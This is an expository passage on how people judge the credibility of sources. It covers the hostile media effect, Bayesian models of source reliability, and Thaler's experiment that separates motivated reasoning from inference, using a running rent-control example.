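Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, studied opinions that people do care about, on climate change, nuclear waste disposal and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. They told American participants about fictional scientists with impressive academic credentials. Some participants read a passage in which the scientist argued that the risk was high, and others read one in which the same scientist argued that it was low. The participants then said whether they considered the scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

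Kahan and colleagues had also measured participants' cultural values, such as how much they favoured equality over hierarchy. People were much more likely to consider the scientist an expert when the conclusion was the usual one among people who shared their values. The scientist had the same credentials in both versions, so the difference must have come from the conclusion.

Kahan and colleagues were mainly interested in how this affects people's beliefs about scientific consensus, which also differed according to their values. Suppose that over the years Daniel reads ten economists. Six think rent control reduces the supply of housing, and four agree with him that it doesn't. He accepts all four who agree with him as experts, but only two of the other six. Looking back, he counts four experts on his side and two on the other. He can then sincerely say that he follows the majority of experts,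 although most of the economists he read disagree with him.

The participants judged knowledge and trustworthiness together, so a "no" could mean that the scientist was ignorant or was slanting the evidence. Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, looked specifically at bias and found that people see those who disagree with them as biased. A common explanation is naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it is. People who assume this expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them, so they conclude that something is distorting the judgment of a well-informed person who disagrees. Credentials do little to reduce this suspicion. A professor of economics can't plausibly be ignorant of the research on rent control, so bias is the easiest way for Daniel to explain what the professor says.

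Kennedy and Pronin also found that the more biased people thought their opponents were, the more they favoured approaches that escalate the conflict. This by itself could mean that hostile people are both more combative and more suspicious, so Kennedy and Pronin experimentally led some participants to see an adversary as biased. These participants responded more combatively. Combative behaviour, in turn, made people look more biased to others and less deserving of cooperation. If Daniel writes the columnist an angry letter about landlords, the columnist will probably see him as biased, and may reply in a way that confirms Daniel's suspicion.

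### When both sides see bias in the same report

Even when a news report presents both sides, supporters of opposing causes often complain that it is biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. One might expect partisans to find some support in such reports, since the students in Lord and colleagues' experiment said that mixed evidence had made them more convinced of their own view.

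In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) first surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone, three days before the 1980 US presidential election, to see whether people think the media are biased against their own side. Two thirds said the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. But these voters may have followed different newspapers and programmes, so some of them could have been right.

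To rule this out, Vallone and colleagues showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about a massacre in Beirut and Israel's responsibility for it. In September 1982, after Israeli forces had moved into the area, Christian militiamen had killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. The researchers recruited the students over the following weeks. Of the 144, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

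The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. Both groups also rated the personal views of the programmes' editors on a similar scale, with averages of 3.8 and 6.9 respectively, so each side thought the editors leaned towards the other.

Both groups therefore placed the coverage about two points away from fair, in opposite directions. If Vallone and colleagues had asked only how fair it was, and not which side it favoured, the two groups would have given similar answers. A balanced report can be a belief-inconsistent message for everyone with a strong opinion, so a study of such reports needs to ask which side people think they favour.

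Vallone and colleagues argue that this has the same origin as biased assimilation, though it looks like the opposite. Suppose Ruth thinks that nine out of ten good studies show rent control reducing supply, while Daniel thinks only two out of ten do. A journalist describes ten studies, five that found a reduction and five that didn't. Ruth thinks the article gives far too much space to the studies that found no reduction, and Daniel thinks it gives far too much to the studies that found one. Both have read the article accurately, but they disagree about what a fair article would contain, and each judges the journalist correctly by their own estimate of the evidence.

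The students in the Beirut study also disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Arab students said that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students said 16% and 57%. The two groups still disagreed about how biased the coverage was after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for these differences, so different standards and different perceptions both seem to have contributed to the disagreement.

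Wishful thinking does not easily explain the differences in perception. Each side expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against it, when people would presumably rather believe the opposite. Pro-Israeli students estimated that 68% of neutral viewers would become more negative towards Israel, while pro-Arab students estimated 37%. Vallone and colleagues suggest that partisans may pay more attention to attacks on their side, or remember them better because nobody on the programme answered them forcefully enough. They had no measure of attention or memory that could test this.

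Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side, with correlations of 0.31 in the pro-Israeli group and 0.41 in the pro-Arab group. Knowledge had a similar effect in Taber and Lodge's experiments. Someone who knows a lot about a subject can think of more facts that a report left out. But the students who knew more also cared more, and the two were too closely related for Vallone and colleagues to separate their effects.

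Strong feelings seem to matter. After the 1980 election, Vallone and colleagues ran several smaller studies in which supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan rated newspaper and magazine articles. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few of the participants still cared much about either candidate. Collins and colleagues' participants didn't need strong feelings to rate a nurse who recommended valium as less credible, but her recommendation was plainly strange. A mild preference for Carter gives a reader only a vague idea of what a fair article would say, so a balanced article may not seem wrong enough for the reader to blame its author.

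One of the two sides in the Beirut study may have been right about the coverage. The neutral students rated it 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli view than to the pro-Arab one. Vallone and colleagues warn against using this rating to decide which side was right, because American opinion generally favoured Israel and students who called themselves neutral may have shared that leaning. The neutral students who thought the coverage was biased against Israel also mostly knew little about the conflict. Neutral students who knew about as much as a typical partisan gave ratings midway between the two sides.

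## When agreement is good evidence about a source

Ruth can reasonably take the column as some evidence that its author understands housing, and Daniel can take it as some evidence of the opposite. Bayesian models show how much each of them should adjust their opinion of the author.

### A source that either knows or guesses

In 2002, Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled a scientist who gets a result from an instrument that may not work. They assumed that the instrument is either fully reliable and always gives the true answer, or fully unreliable and gives answers that have nothing to do with the truth. The same model works for a columnist. It needs three numbers:

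- *h* is the reader's prior belief, the probability that the claim is true;
- *r* is the probability, before reading, that the columnist is reliable;
- *a* is the probability that an unreliable columnist would make the claim anyway, whether or not it is true.

Suppose Ruth's prior belief is 0.8 and Daniel's is 0.2. Neither has heard of the columnist, so both set *r* at 0.5. Both also think an unreliable columnist is as likely to make the claim as to deny it, so *a* is 0.5.

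Out of 100 situations that look to Ruth exactly like this one, the columnist is reliable in 50 and guessing in 50. The claim is true in 40 of the 50 reliable cases, so the reliable columnist makes it 40 times. The guessing columnist makes it 25 times. Reliable writers therefore account for 40 of the 65 columns that make the claim, and Ruth should raise her estimate of the columnist's reliability from 0.50 to 0.62. In Daniel's 100 situations, the reliable columnist makes the claim only 10 times and the guessing one still makes it 25 times, so his estimate should fall to 10 out of 35, or 0.29.

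Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the general formula:

reliability after the report = *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

The numerator is the probability that a reliable columnist makes the claim, and the denominator is the probability that any columnist does. The result is higher than *r* when *h* is greater than *rh* + (1 − *r*)*a*, which simplifies to *h* > *a*. A claim should therefore increase a reader's trust in its source if the probability that the claim is true is higher than the probability that an unreliable source would make it.

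The same imaginary situations show what the two readers should now think about rent control. The claim is true in 60 of the 65 cases in which Ruth sees it, so her belief should rise to 0.92. It is true in 15 of Daniel's 35 cases, so his should rise to 0.43. The column narrows their gap on rent control from 60 points to 49, but it opens a gap of 33 points about the columnist, on whom they had agreed completely. Neither reader has made a mistake, so this belief-consistency effect is not a bias.

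The effect is also fairly large. If people used a seven-point scale evenly, from certainly unreliable to certainly reliable, a gap of 0.33 would equal two points. Scharrer and colleagues found a gap of about 2.1 points with easy texts on climate change. People may not use rating scales this way, but a large gap doesn't by itself show that readers were unfair.

The value of *a* matters as much as the reader's opinion, because agreement is good evidence about a source only when the source wouldn't have said the same thing anyway. If the column appears in a landlords' magazine, whose writers would criticize rent control whatever the facts, *a* might be 0.95. Ruth's trust in the columnist should then fall slightly, to 0.46, even though she agrees. If the claim is one that careless writers hardly ever make, *a* might be 0.1, and Daniel's trust should rise to 0.67 even though he thinks the claim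 is probably false.

### When readers already know the source

The effect should be smaller for a columnist with an established reputation. This table shows the estimates after the same column for three values of *r*, with *a* still at 0.5. The gaps are rounded after subtraction.

| Reliability before the column | Ruth's estimate after | Daniel's estimate after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
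| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

If both readers start at 0.9, the gap is less than half as large as if they start at 0.5. Ruth can't think much better of the columnist than she already does, and one doubtful claim isn't enough to make Daniel give up his high opinion. The gap is also small if both start out thinking the columnist is nearly worthless, because agreement does little to raise such a low opinion.

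This predicts that a label giving readers definite information about an unknown author's reliability, good or bad, should shrink the belief-consistency effect, while a label that gives no such information should not change it. However, a label can also increase the effect. Readers might assume that an unsigned web page is worthless and then learn that a journalist wrote it. If this raises the probability they assign to the author being reliable from 0.1 to 0.5, the effect triples, because they now consider the author credible enough to judge by the claim.

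The prediction assumes that both readers believe the label and take it to mean the same thing. Daniel, for example, might learn that the columnist is a professor of economics and conclude that economics professors favour landlords. Hovland and Weiss's experiment crossed credible and discredited names with agreement, but it can't test the prediction because every article carried a name that most students already had an opinion about. A proper test also needs readers who see the text without a label.

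### Sources that point the wrong way

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst possible source is useless, but Daniel might think the columnist is worse than that. In a model by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, a source can be anti-reliable, meaning that its claims are more often false than true. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another, which a suspicious buyer takes as a reason to choose the other. A traveller who asks a systematic liar for directions should likewise turn right when told to turn left.

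In Olsson and Angere's model, the reader gives a weight to every rate, from 0 to 1, at which the source might be right. A rate of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. After each report, the reader gives more weight to the rates that fit it. As in the simpler model with *a* at 0.5, the average rate goes up after a claim the reader thinks is probably true and down after one they think is probably false.

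If the average is below 0.5, reading a claim lowers the reader's belief in it. If Daniel already thinks the columnist is right only 30% of the time and Ruth thinks it's 70%, the column would lower his belief about rent control from 0.20 to 0.10 and raise hers from 0.80 to 0.90. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, two readers can still end up further apart if one trusts the source much more than the other, but they can't move in opposite directions, because reading a claim never lowers a reader's belief in it.

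Participants in Collins and colleagues' experiments treated some sources as anti-reliable, and research on politics provides similar evidence. In *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, Madsen and Pilditch (2018) simulated an election using figures from an earlier study of American voters, which estimate how likely a politician is to support a statement if it is true and if it is false. For a trustworthy expert the figures were 0.80 and 0.22, so a voter who began at even odds would end up 78% sure of the statement. For someone both untrustworthy and inexpert they were 0.18 and 0.71, which would lower the same voter's belief to 20%. Trust determined whether belief rose or fell, since an untrustworthy expert also lowered it, to 37%, while a trustworthy person with no expertise raised it to 58%.

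The model also refines the prediction about labels, because it separates how good a source is from how much readers know about it. Merdes and colleagues gave their simulated readers a vague initial opinion, with an average rate of two thirds but substantial weight on everything from poor to excellent. If Ruth and Daniel start from this opinion, one column moves their averages to 0.72 and 0.58, a gap of 0.14. If they instead start with the same average because they have seen roughly 20 of the columnist's past claims turn out true and 10 false, the same column leaves a gap of less than 0.02. A label that gave readers a track record could therefore nearly eliminate the effect without making the author look any better.

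Simulated societies of people who follow Olsson and Angere's model tend to split into opposing camps, according to Collins and colleagues. This can begin even when nobody starts out hostile. Suppose Daniel's prior belief in a claim is only 0.10, and his opinion of the columnist is the vague but favourable one that Merdes and colleagues used. He reads five columns that each make the claim. After each one he updates both his belief and his trust, and he uses the new values to judge the next.

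The first two columns raise his belief from 10% to 18% and then 21%. But he thinks both claims are probably false, so his estimate of how often the columnist is right has dropped to 47%. The third column therefore lowers his belief to 19%, the fourth to 14%, and the fifth to 8%, below where he started. Ruth, starting at 90%, would be more than 99% sure after five columns. On the model's own assumptions, though, Daniel has reasoned incorrectly. Five separate reports from a source he initially thought was right more than half the time should have raised his belief to 40%.

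### Counting a report twice

Daniel's mistake is easiest to see with a single column and Bovens and Hartmann's formula. Ruth again has a prior belief of 0.8, with *r* and *a* both at 0.5, so her belief after reading the column should be 0.92. If she first uses the column to raise her estimate of the columnist's reliability to 0.62, and then uses that higher estimate when she updates her belief about rent control on the same column, she ends up at 0.94.

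Ruth and Daniel have each counted the column twice, first to judge how far to trust the columnist and then, weighted by that trust, to update their beliefs about rent control. This changes Ruth's result only a little, but Daniel, who lowers his trust in the columnist before he updates his belief, ends up at 0.31 instead of 0.43. Correct reasoning would have narrowed their disagreement from 60 points to 49, but double counting widens it to 63.

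Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. They argue that it explains why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine also tend to disagree about which experts are credible. In their model, different first impressions of an expert lead to lasting disagreement about the facts. Even people who start with the same beliefs and receive the same information can end up disagreeing just because they encountered the experts in a different order.

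The order of claims can matter with a single source too. Suppose the columnist first claims that rent control reduces supply and later denies it. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source can't contradict itself, so Ruth should ignore both columns and return to her prior belief of 0.80. If she instead updates her belief and trust after each column and carries the results forward, her belief ends at 0.74, or at 0.71 if the denial comes first.

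This differs slightly from using one column twice. After the first column, Ruth's belief and her trust depend on each other, because if the claim is false, the columnist can't be reliable. She loses that connection if she remembers only the new number for each. Daniel lost it too over his five columns. He treated each new one as more evidence against the columnist and forgot that if the claim was true, the earlier columns had been right.

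To avoid this, a reader would have to remember every report and recalculate from the original beliefs each time. Merdes and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Their deeper objection is that such a reader never uses the updated estimate of reliability to judge the next report, so learning it in a sense serves no purpose. They conclude that neither method is a fully satisfactory account of how people should judge sources. The formula for a single report is still correct under its assumptions, but judging a newspaper over many reports is harder.

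### Why news outlets confirm what their audiences believe

If readers find sources more credible when they agree with them, outlets have a reason to report what their readers already believe. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) presents an economic model of this. In the model, readers don't know which outlets are good, so they reasonably infer that an outlet is better when it reports what they expected. Outlets that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs. According to *Spin Cycle*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, an outlet may hold back evidence against its audience's view even if it believes the evidence.

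Bovens and Hartmann's numbers give a rough idea of the incentive. If an outlet's readers all think like Ruth, its reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when it reports that rent control reduces supply, and falls to 0.29 when it reports that it doesn't. Suppose the outlet knows for certain that the claim is false. As long as nobody finds out the truth, honesty leaves its reputation 0.33 lower than lying would. If the truth comes out, an outlet that denied the claim rises to 0.67 and one that made it drops to zero. On average, honesty is better for its reputation only if the truth has more than about a one-in-three chance of coming out.

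Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model are more sophisticated, because they know that outlets have an incentive to tell readers what they already believe. Outlets still slant their reporting, which can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence about what happened. A newspaper has less reason to tell readers what they already believe about tomorrow's weather than about the long-run effects of rent control, which they may never be able to check. The model also predicts that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce slant.

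This in turn affects the value of *a*. Once Ruth suspects that a newspaper would criticize rent control to please readers like her, its agreement with her is much weaker evidence of its quality. If she doesn't suspect this, she will trust the newspaper more for telling her what she already thought.

### Where the defence stops

The formula takes the reader's prior belief as given, so it can show that Daniel drew the right conclusion about the columnist from a belief of 0.2, but not that he should have had that belief. If he acquired it carelessly, he will distrust good columnists for reasons that look logical. Someone nearly certain that the earth is flat can use the same formula to conclude that astronomers are unreliable.

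Even readers with no such errors gain little from judging sources this way. In Merdes and colleagues' simulations, each reader started with no opinion on the claim and received ten reports from one source. Readers who adjusted their trust after every report were hardly more accurate in the end than those who kept it fixed at two thirds. None of them learned to recognize a consistent liar, because a source that repeats a false claim looks just like one that repeats a true claim.

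Merdes and colleagues then told the readers how often claims of this kind were true. Readers who used Olsson and Angere's model became better at judging their sources, but the accuracy of their final beliefs improved much less. When nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, readers who updated their trust relied so heavily on what they already expected that they practically ignored the reports. With a reliable source, readers who used Olsson and Angere's model did worse than those who never changed their trust.

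The defence also depends on where the prior belief came from. Suppose Ruth had no view on rent control and gave the claim a probability of 0.5. She read one column, which raised her belief to 0.75 and left her trust in the columnist at 0.5. A month later she has forgotten the column but not the opinion, and she reads a second column by the same writer making the same claim. If she uses 0.75 as her prior belief, she will raise her trust to 0.60. But that prior came from the same columnist. If an unreliable columnist would repeat an old opinion, the second column gives her no new evidence, and her trust should stay at 0.5.

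Less obvious connections also cause problems. Bovens and Hartmann consider what happens when the same theory supports both a hypothesis and the instrument that tests it. Ruth might believe a theory of housing markets that makes her claim likely, and trust the columnist to be reliable only if that theory is correct. Suppose the theory has a 60% chance of being right if her claim is true and 10% if it is false. With *h* at 0.8, the columnist still has a 50% chance of being reliable. After the column, her trust should rise to 0.66, more than the 0.62 in the original example, but her belief should rise only to 0.88 instead of 0.92. Her belief rises less because, if her claim is false, the theory is probably false too, so the columnist is probably guessing and could easily have made the claim anyway.

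Bovens and Hartmann show that when a claim has a high prior probability, a report of it is stronger evidence if the grounds for trusting the source are independent of the claim. When the claim is unlikely, the report can be stronger evidence if those grounds rest on the same theory as the claim. One way to get independent grounds is to test the source on questions whose answers are already known. Archaeologists can test a dating technique on objects with dates carved into them, and Ruth could look up what the columnist predicted about rents five years ago.

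Other independent sources can also help. After the first column, Daniel's estimate of the columnist's reliability fell from 0.50 to 0.29. If a second writer he knows nothing about makes the same claim without copying the first, his estimate should recover to 0.46, and a third would take it to 0.58. Their agreement gives him more reason to think the claim is true, and so to think the columnist is reliable. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested this model of reliability with both independent and partly dependent sources. Their results supported it, with participants initially thinking less of a source that made an unlikely claim. This helps Daniel only if he keeps reading writers who disagree with him and doesn't assume they have all copied one another.

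More reports from the same source may never settle the matter. In *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023), a sender who wants to mislead people sends messages that an honest sender could plausibly have sent if the facts were different. Readers who are unsure of both the facts and the sender's honesty can still disagree after infinitely many messages. Daniel could read the columnist for the rest of his life and still find two explanations that fit equally well: the columnist is honest and rent control reduces supply, or the columnist is dishonest and rent control doesn't.

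This makes it hard to identify bias from a gap in ratings, because the gap may come entirely from readers' prior beliefs. But under the formula, a reader's trust shouldn't change if the reader gives a claim even odds and an unreliable source is equally likely to make it or deny it, because *h* then equals *a*. If trust still rises when the reader would like the claim to be true, inference from prior belief can't explain the rise. The economist Michael Thaler based an experiment on this idea.

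## Experiments that separate motivated reasoning from inference

Ruth and Daniel disagree about rent control. If Ruth trusts the columnist more than Daniel does, the reason could be what each believes or what each wants to be true. We can't tell which from their ratings, because both want their own beliefs to be right. Most experiments on the belief-consistency effect compare people like Ruth and Daniel, so psychologists have argued since the 1970s about what the results mean.

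### Kunda's theory

Early social psychologists assumed that people sometimes believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every experiment offered as evidence could also be explained without wishes. A student who usually gets good marks and then fails an exam may blame the exam out of pride, but the earlier marks also make it reasonable to suspect the exam. Some theorists concluded that it might never be possible to distinguish the two explanations by experiment.

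In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) thought the dispute had lasted partly because researchers had paid too little attention to how wishes could change reasoning. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they consider most appropriate. When they have a directional goal, they want a particular answer and use the methods most likely to produce it.

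Accuracy goals seem to make people more careful. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments were less influenced by what they had learned first, for example when they judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. This happened only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Being told afterwards, but before answering, made no difference, so they must have been taking in the evidence differently and not just answering more cautiously.

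In Kunda's theory, directional goals affect what people remember and which rules they apply. Someone who wants to succeed at university may recall more past successes than failures and work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work. They then feel they have fairly reached the conclusion that they will succeed, because they don't notice that they have used only some of what they know. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

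According to the theory, people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. If Daniel wants to distrust the columnist, he needs a reason, such as an earlier column praising a property developer. He would have a harder time if the columnist had spent ten years organizing tenants, and he might have to admit that the column was honest.

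This explains how motivated reasoning could work but doesn't make it much easier to detect. In Edwards and Smith's experiments, people searched their memories for objections to arguments they disagreed with. They could have been defending a belief they were fond of or checking a claim that seemed wrong to them.

### Why the usual experiments can't tell

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize the two most common designs. In one, which they call outcome switching, participants read about identical methods that lead to a conclusion they like or to one they don't, as in Lord and colleagues' death penalty studies. In the other, party cues, participants read identical information endorsed by a political ally or an opponent.

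Both designs assign people to conditions at random, but researchers can attribute a difference to motivation only if the conditions differ in nothing else that matters. Switching a study's conclusion changes both whether readers want to believe it and whether it fits what they already think. Bovens and Hartmann's formula produced a gap of 0.33 between Ruth's and Daniel's trust in the columnist, even though the calculation did not include what either of them wanted to believe. Party cues have a similar problem. A Democrat who learns that a Republican senator endorses a claim may want to reject it, but may also think that Republican senators are usually wrong.

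Druckman and McGrath (2019) raised the same difficulty about research on climate change. People who want only to be accurate will still discount evidence from a source they consider unreliable, so discounting alone doesn't show that someone is protecting a belief.

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by giving people good or bad news whose reliability is known, and checking whether they respond more to the good news. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, lists three such experiments that found a stronger response to good news and five that found no evidence of one. People in these experiments tend to respond too little to news of any kind, which can hide a smaller effect of what they want to be true.

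Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, says scholars now mostly agree that a successful test must change people's motives experimentally, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly. Thaler instead left people's motives as they were and designed a message from which an unmotivated person could infer nothing.

### A message that carries no information

*The Fake News Effect*, published in an economics journal in 2024, describes a three-step experiment. In one question, participants read that the rate of murder and manslaughter in the United States was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. They then estimated the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency.

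First, participants guessed a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. This number is the median of their belief. Suppose a Republican says 56.

Next, the computer showed a message saying that the answer was either greater than or less than 56. The message came from a randomly chosen source, either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants knew this, but they didn't know which source had sent the message.

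Finally, they estimated the probability that the message had come from True News, in steps of one tenth. They were judging a source's reliability after a single claim, as Ruth and Daniel did with the columnist.

The Republican's guess of 56 implies a probability of 0.5 that the answer is greater than 56. True News would send the message "greater than 56" if the answer were above 56, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 56, so for the Republican each source was equally likely to send it. In the reliability formula, *h* and *a* are both 0.5, so trust doesn't change. The same is true of the message "less than 56", and of the messages sent to a Democrat who guessed 50. This holds however much the prior beliefs of Republicans and Democrats differ, because each message is based on the recipient's own guess.

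Comparing the two messages also rules out several other mistakes. People who respond too weakly to evidence, or who cling to their first opinion of a source, would make the same mistake with both messages. So would people who count a report twice, because counting it the first time doesn't change their trust in the source.

In Thaler's model, motivated reasoners act as if they had received an extra piece of evidence in favour of what they want to believe. The odds that a source is truthful are then the product of three numbers:

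odds after the message = odds before × strength of the evidence × strength of the motive

The experiment sets the likelihood ratio of the evidence to 1, meaning that a reliable source and an unreliable one are equally likely to send each message. If people's trust in the source still depends on which message they see, motive is the only term left in the model that can explain it.

Thaler recruited participants on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. Of the 1,300 who finished, 987 passed the attention checks. Of these, 627 preferred the Democratic Party, 270 preferred the Republican Party, and 90 had no preference and were left out of most of the analysis. The experiment covered nine political topics, including crime, refugees, climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination in hiring. For each topic, Thaler hypothesized which answer each party's supporters would like to be true. On the murder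 question, these were "greater than" for Republicans and "less than" for Democrats. Participants received $3 and could raise their chance of winning another $10 by guessing and judging the source accurately.

Participants put the chance that a message came from True News 9.1 percentage points higher when it favoured their own party (standard error 0.6 points), and the gap was clear on eight of the nine topics. The average answer was about 57%, so they gave roughly 62% for messages that favoured their party and 53% for messages that didn't. In the model, a welcome message multiplied the odds that the source was True News by about 1.2, and an unwelcome one divided them by about the same factor.

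The gap in trust was larger among people with stronger party preferences. Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone who rates the two parties almost equally, and 14 points for someone who rates one party 100 out of 100 and the other zero. The gap came from both extra trust and extra distrust. Participants trusted messages that favoured their party 3.7 points more than messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, and trusted messages that favoured the other party 4.8 points less than the neutral ones.

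The effect was smaller when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with 982 people who preferred one of the parties. It was 7.1 points on questions with the same wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded political questions. Thaler registered the plan for the second experiment before running it, but registered the first in 2020, nearly two years after collecting the data. Seven points is therefore probably a better estimate than nine for the original questions, and the effect evidently depends heavily on the question.

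### Whether the first guesses were right

The test assumes that people think the answer is equally likely to be above or below their first guess. Suppose the Republican who wrote 56 actually thinks the answer is slightly more likely to be higher. The message "greater than 56" is then weak evidence that the source is truthful, even for someone who doesn't care about the answer. If the two sources are equally likely and people think the answer has only a 54.5% chance of being on their party's side of their guess, inference without any motivated reasoning would produce the entire 9.1-point gap.

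Thaler checked several ways this could have happened. Participants may have misunderstood what a median is and given their average instead. The two differ when a person's beliefs are lopsided, for example when they think the answer is probably about 50 but might be 200. Participants also gave lower and upper bounds for each answer, and 32% of guesses on the political questions were exactly halfway between them. The gap was about 10 points for those guesses and about 8 for the rest.

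Participants could also have given wrong guesses on purpose. Someone who thinks a number could equally well be anything from 0 to 20 should guess 10. But by guessing 20, they could be certain that any "greater than" message was false. They would lose 5 points on the guess, on average, and gain 25 on the judgment of the source. In the first round, participants didn't yet know they would be judging a source. If they had later started to guess wrong on purpose, their guesses would have got worse and their judgments better, but both scores stayed almost the same.

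People trusted messages that moved them away from the average, but Thaler didn't find this effect on the neutral questions. If the cause were instead that people had guessed too close to what they thought everyone else would say, the effect would have appeared on those questions too.

It is harder to exclude the possibility that participants guessed quickly, then thought again when the question reappeared with the message and arrived at an answer more favourable to their party. Thaler found that they spent about the same time on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), so welcome messages didn't make them think for longer. But second thoughts could favour someone's party whichever message they had seen. A Republican who looks at the murder question again may remember more reports of rising crime just from having heard more of them. Some of the 9 points could therefore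 come from memory rather than from a wish to reach a particular answer.

Thaler also assumed, without measuring it, that people want their party's usual position to be true. For instance, he assumed that Republicans would want to hear that refugees increased violent crime, though they would presumably not be pleased about the crime itself. If the gap does come from motives, people seem to want facts that support their side more than they want good news. Participants also trusted messages more when these implied that they had done better than other people in the experiment, so politics isn't the only such motive.

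### What payment removes

People lose nothing by giving a wrong answer on a survey, so they can use their answers to show support for their own side. A Democrat might say that the murder rate fell under Obama without being willing to bet on it. When researchers pay for correct answers, people who answer this way risk missing out on money. If a partisan gap disappears under these conditions, it probably came from answers people didn't believe or hadn't bothered to think about, whereas a gap that remains is more likely to reflect what they think.

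The gap in Thaler's experiment appeared even though participants were paid for accurate answers, but they would have lost little money by favoring their side instead of reporting what they believed. Someone who thinks the two sources are equally likely earns an average of 75 points by saying so and 74 by claiming that the chance of True News is 60%, a difference worth at most one cent. Thaler also paid everyone, so the experiment can't show how much larger the gap would have been without payment.

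Half of the participants guessed the number again after judging the source, which provides a better test. People who only wanted to support their party would already have done so in their first guess, and the message would give them no reason to go further. Thaler found that participants were more likely to change their guess in the direction of a message if it favoured their party. Nearly all of this difference disappeared once he controlled for how much they trusted each source, so they apparently did believe the messages they said they trusted. The messages also tended to move people's guesses away from the average guess, so a source can polarize people even when its messages contain no information.

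If Kunda's theory is right, payment has another limit, because people who think they are being objective will give the same biased answer with or without it. Kunda cites several experiments in which neither incentives nor warnings to be accurate removed a bias, and argues that an accuracy goal helps only if people know a better method and can use it. Sometimes the goal makes judgments worse, as when people who expected to justify their predictions about someone were more influenced by irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying harder to use everything they had read. Practice didn't correct the bias in Thaler's experiment either. Participants trusted welcome messages more than unwelcome ones in every round.

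### How large partisan bias is

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues (2018) pooled the results of 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 participants. They defined partisan bias as the tendency to judge otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's political beliefs or allegiances than when it challenges them. Liberals and conservatives showed similar levels of this bias.

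Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, replied that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the researchers who ran the 51 experiments had chosen their issues and materials for purposes other than comparing the left with the right. According to *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, the response by Ditto, Clark and colleagues (2019), Baron and Jost also argued that the experiments measured rational Bayesian updating instead of bias.

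The point about Bayesian updating matters more here. The definition that Ditto and colleagues used also covers outcome switching and party cues, so the objection from Tappin and colleagues applies to the combined result. An average over 51 experiments is more precise than a single experiment, but if each of them mixes motive with inference, the average does too. The similarity between liberals and conservatives doesn't help to separate motive from inference, because people who reason honestly from opposite beliefs would also show similar gaps.

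Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, used material closer to everyday news. Each month, a panel of journalists chose the three most important Reuters stories about the US federal government. The researchers mixed these with three false stories, either widely circulated fakes or ones the journalists had made up, and paid people to pick out the true ones. About 15,000 people took part in 11 monthly surveys.

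Given a typical true story and a typical false one, 82% of people would choose the true one, according to Angelucci and Prat's model. People with a party preference were only about 2 percentage points more likely to choose a true story if it reflected well on their party than if it reflected badly. People over 52 were 6 points more likely to choose the true story than younger people. The largest difference was 18 points, with older, college-educated white men with high incomes more likely to choose the true story than people with none of these characteristics. That difference combines five characteristics, but each of them had a larger effect than party did.

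We can't attribute the 2 points to motive alone, because people may also know more about stories that favour their party, or find them more plausible for good reasons. Even so, the gap is much smaller than the 9 points in Thaler's experiment, perhaps partly because many people had already heard the true stories. Kunda's theory predicts that people believe what they want only as far as the evidence lets them, and Thaler's messages contained no evidence. In Thaler's model, likewise, a motive strong enough to create a 9-point gap when people are at even odds creates a gap of only about 3 points when the evidence has already made them 90% sure.

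Angelucci and Prat also asked people which events had happened, not whether they trusted the source. Two people can agree that a city's rents rose by 5% after a new law and still disagree about whether a columnist has explained the increase fairly. Angelucci told the American Economic Association that even when Americans agree on the facts, "we draw completely different conclusions from that".

### Dividing the gap

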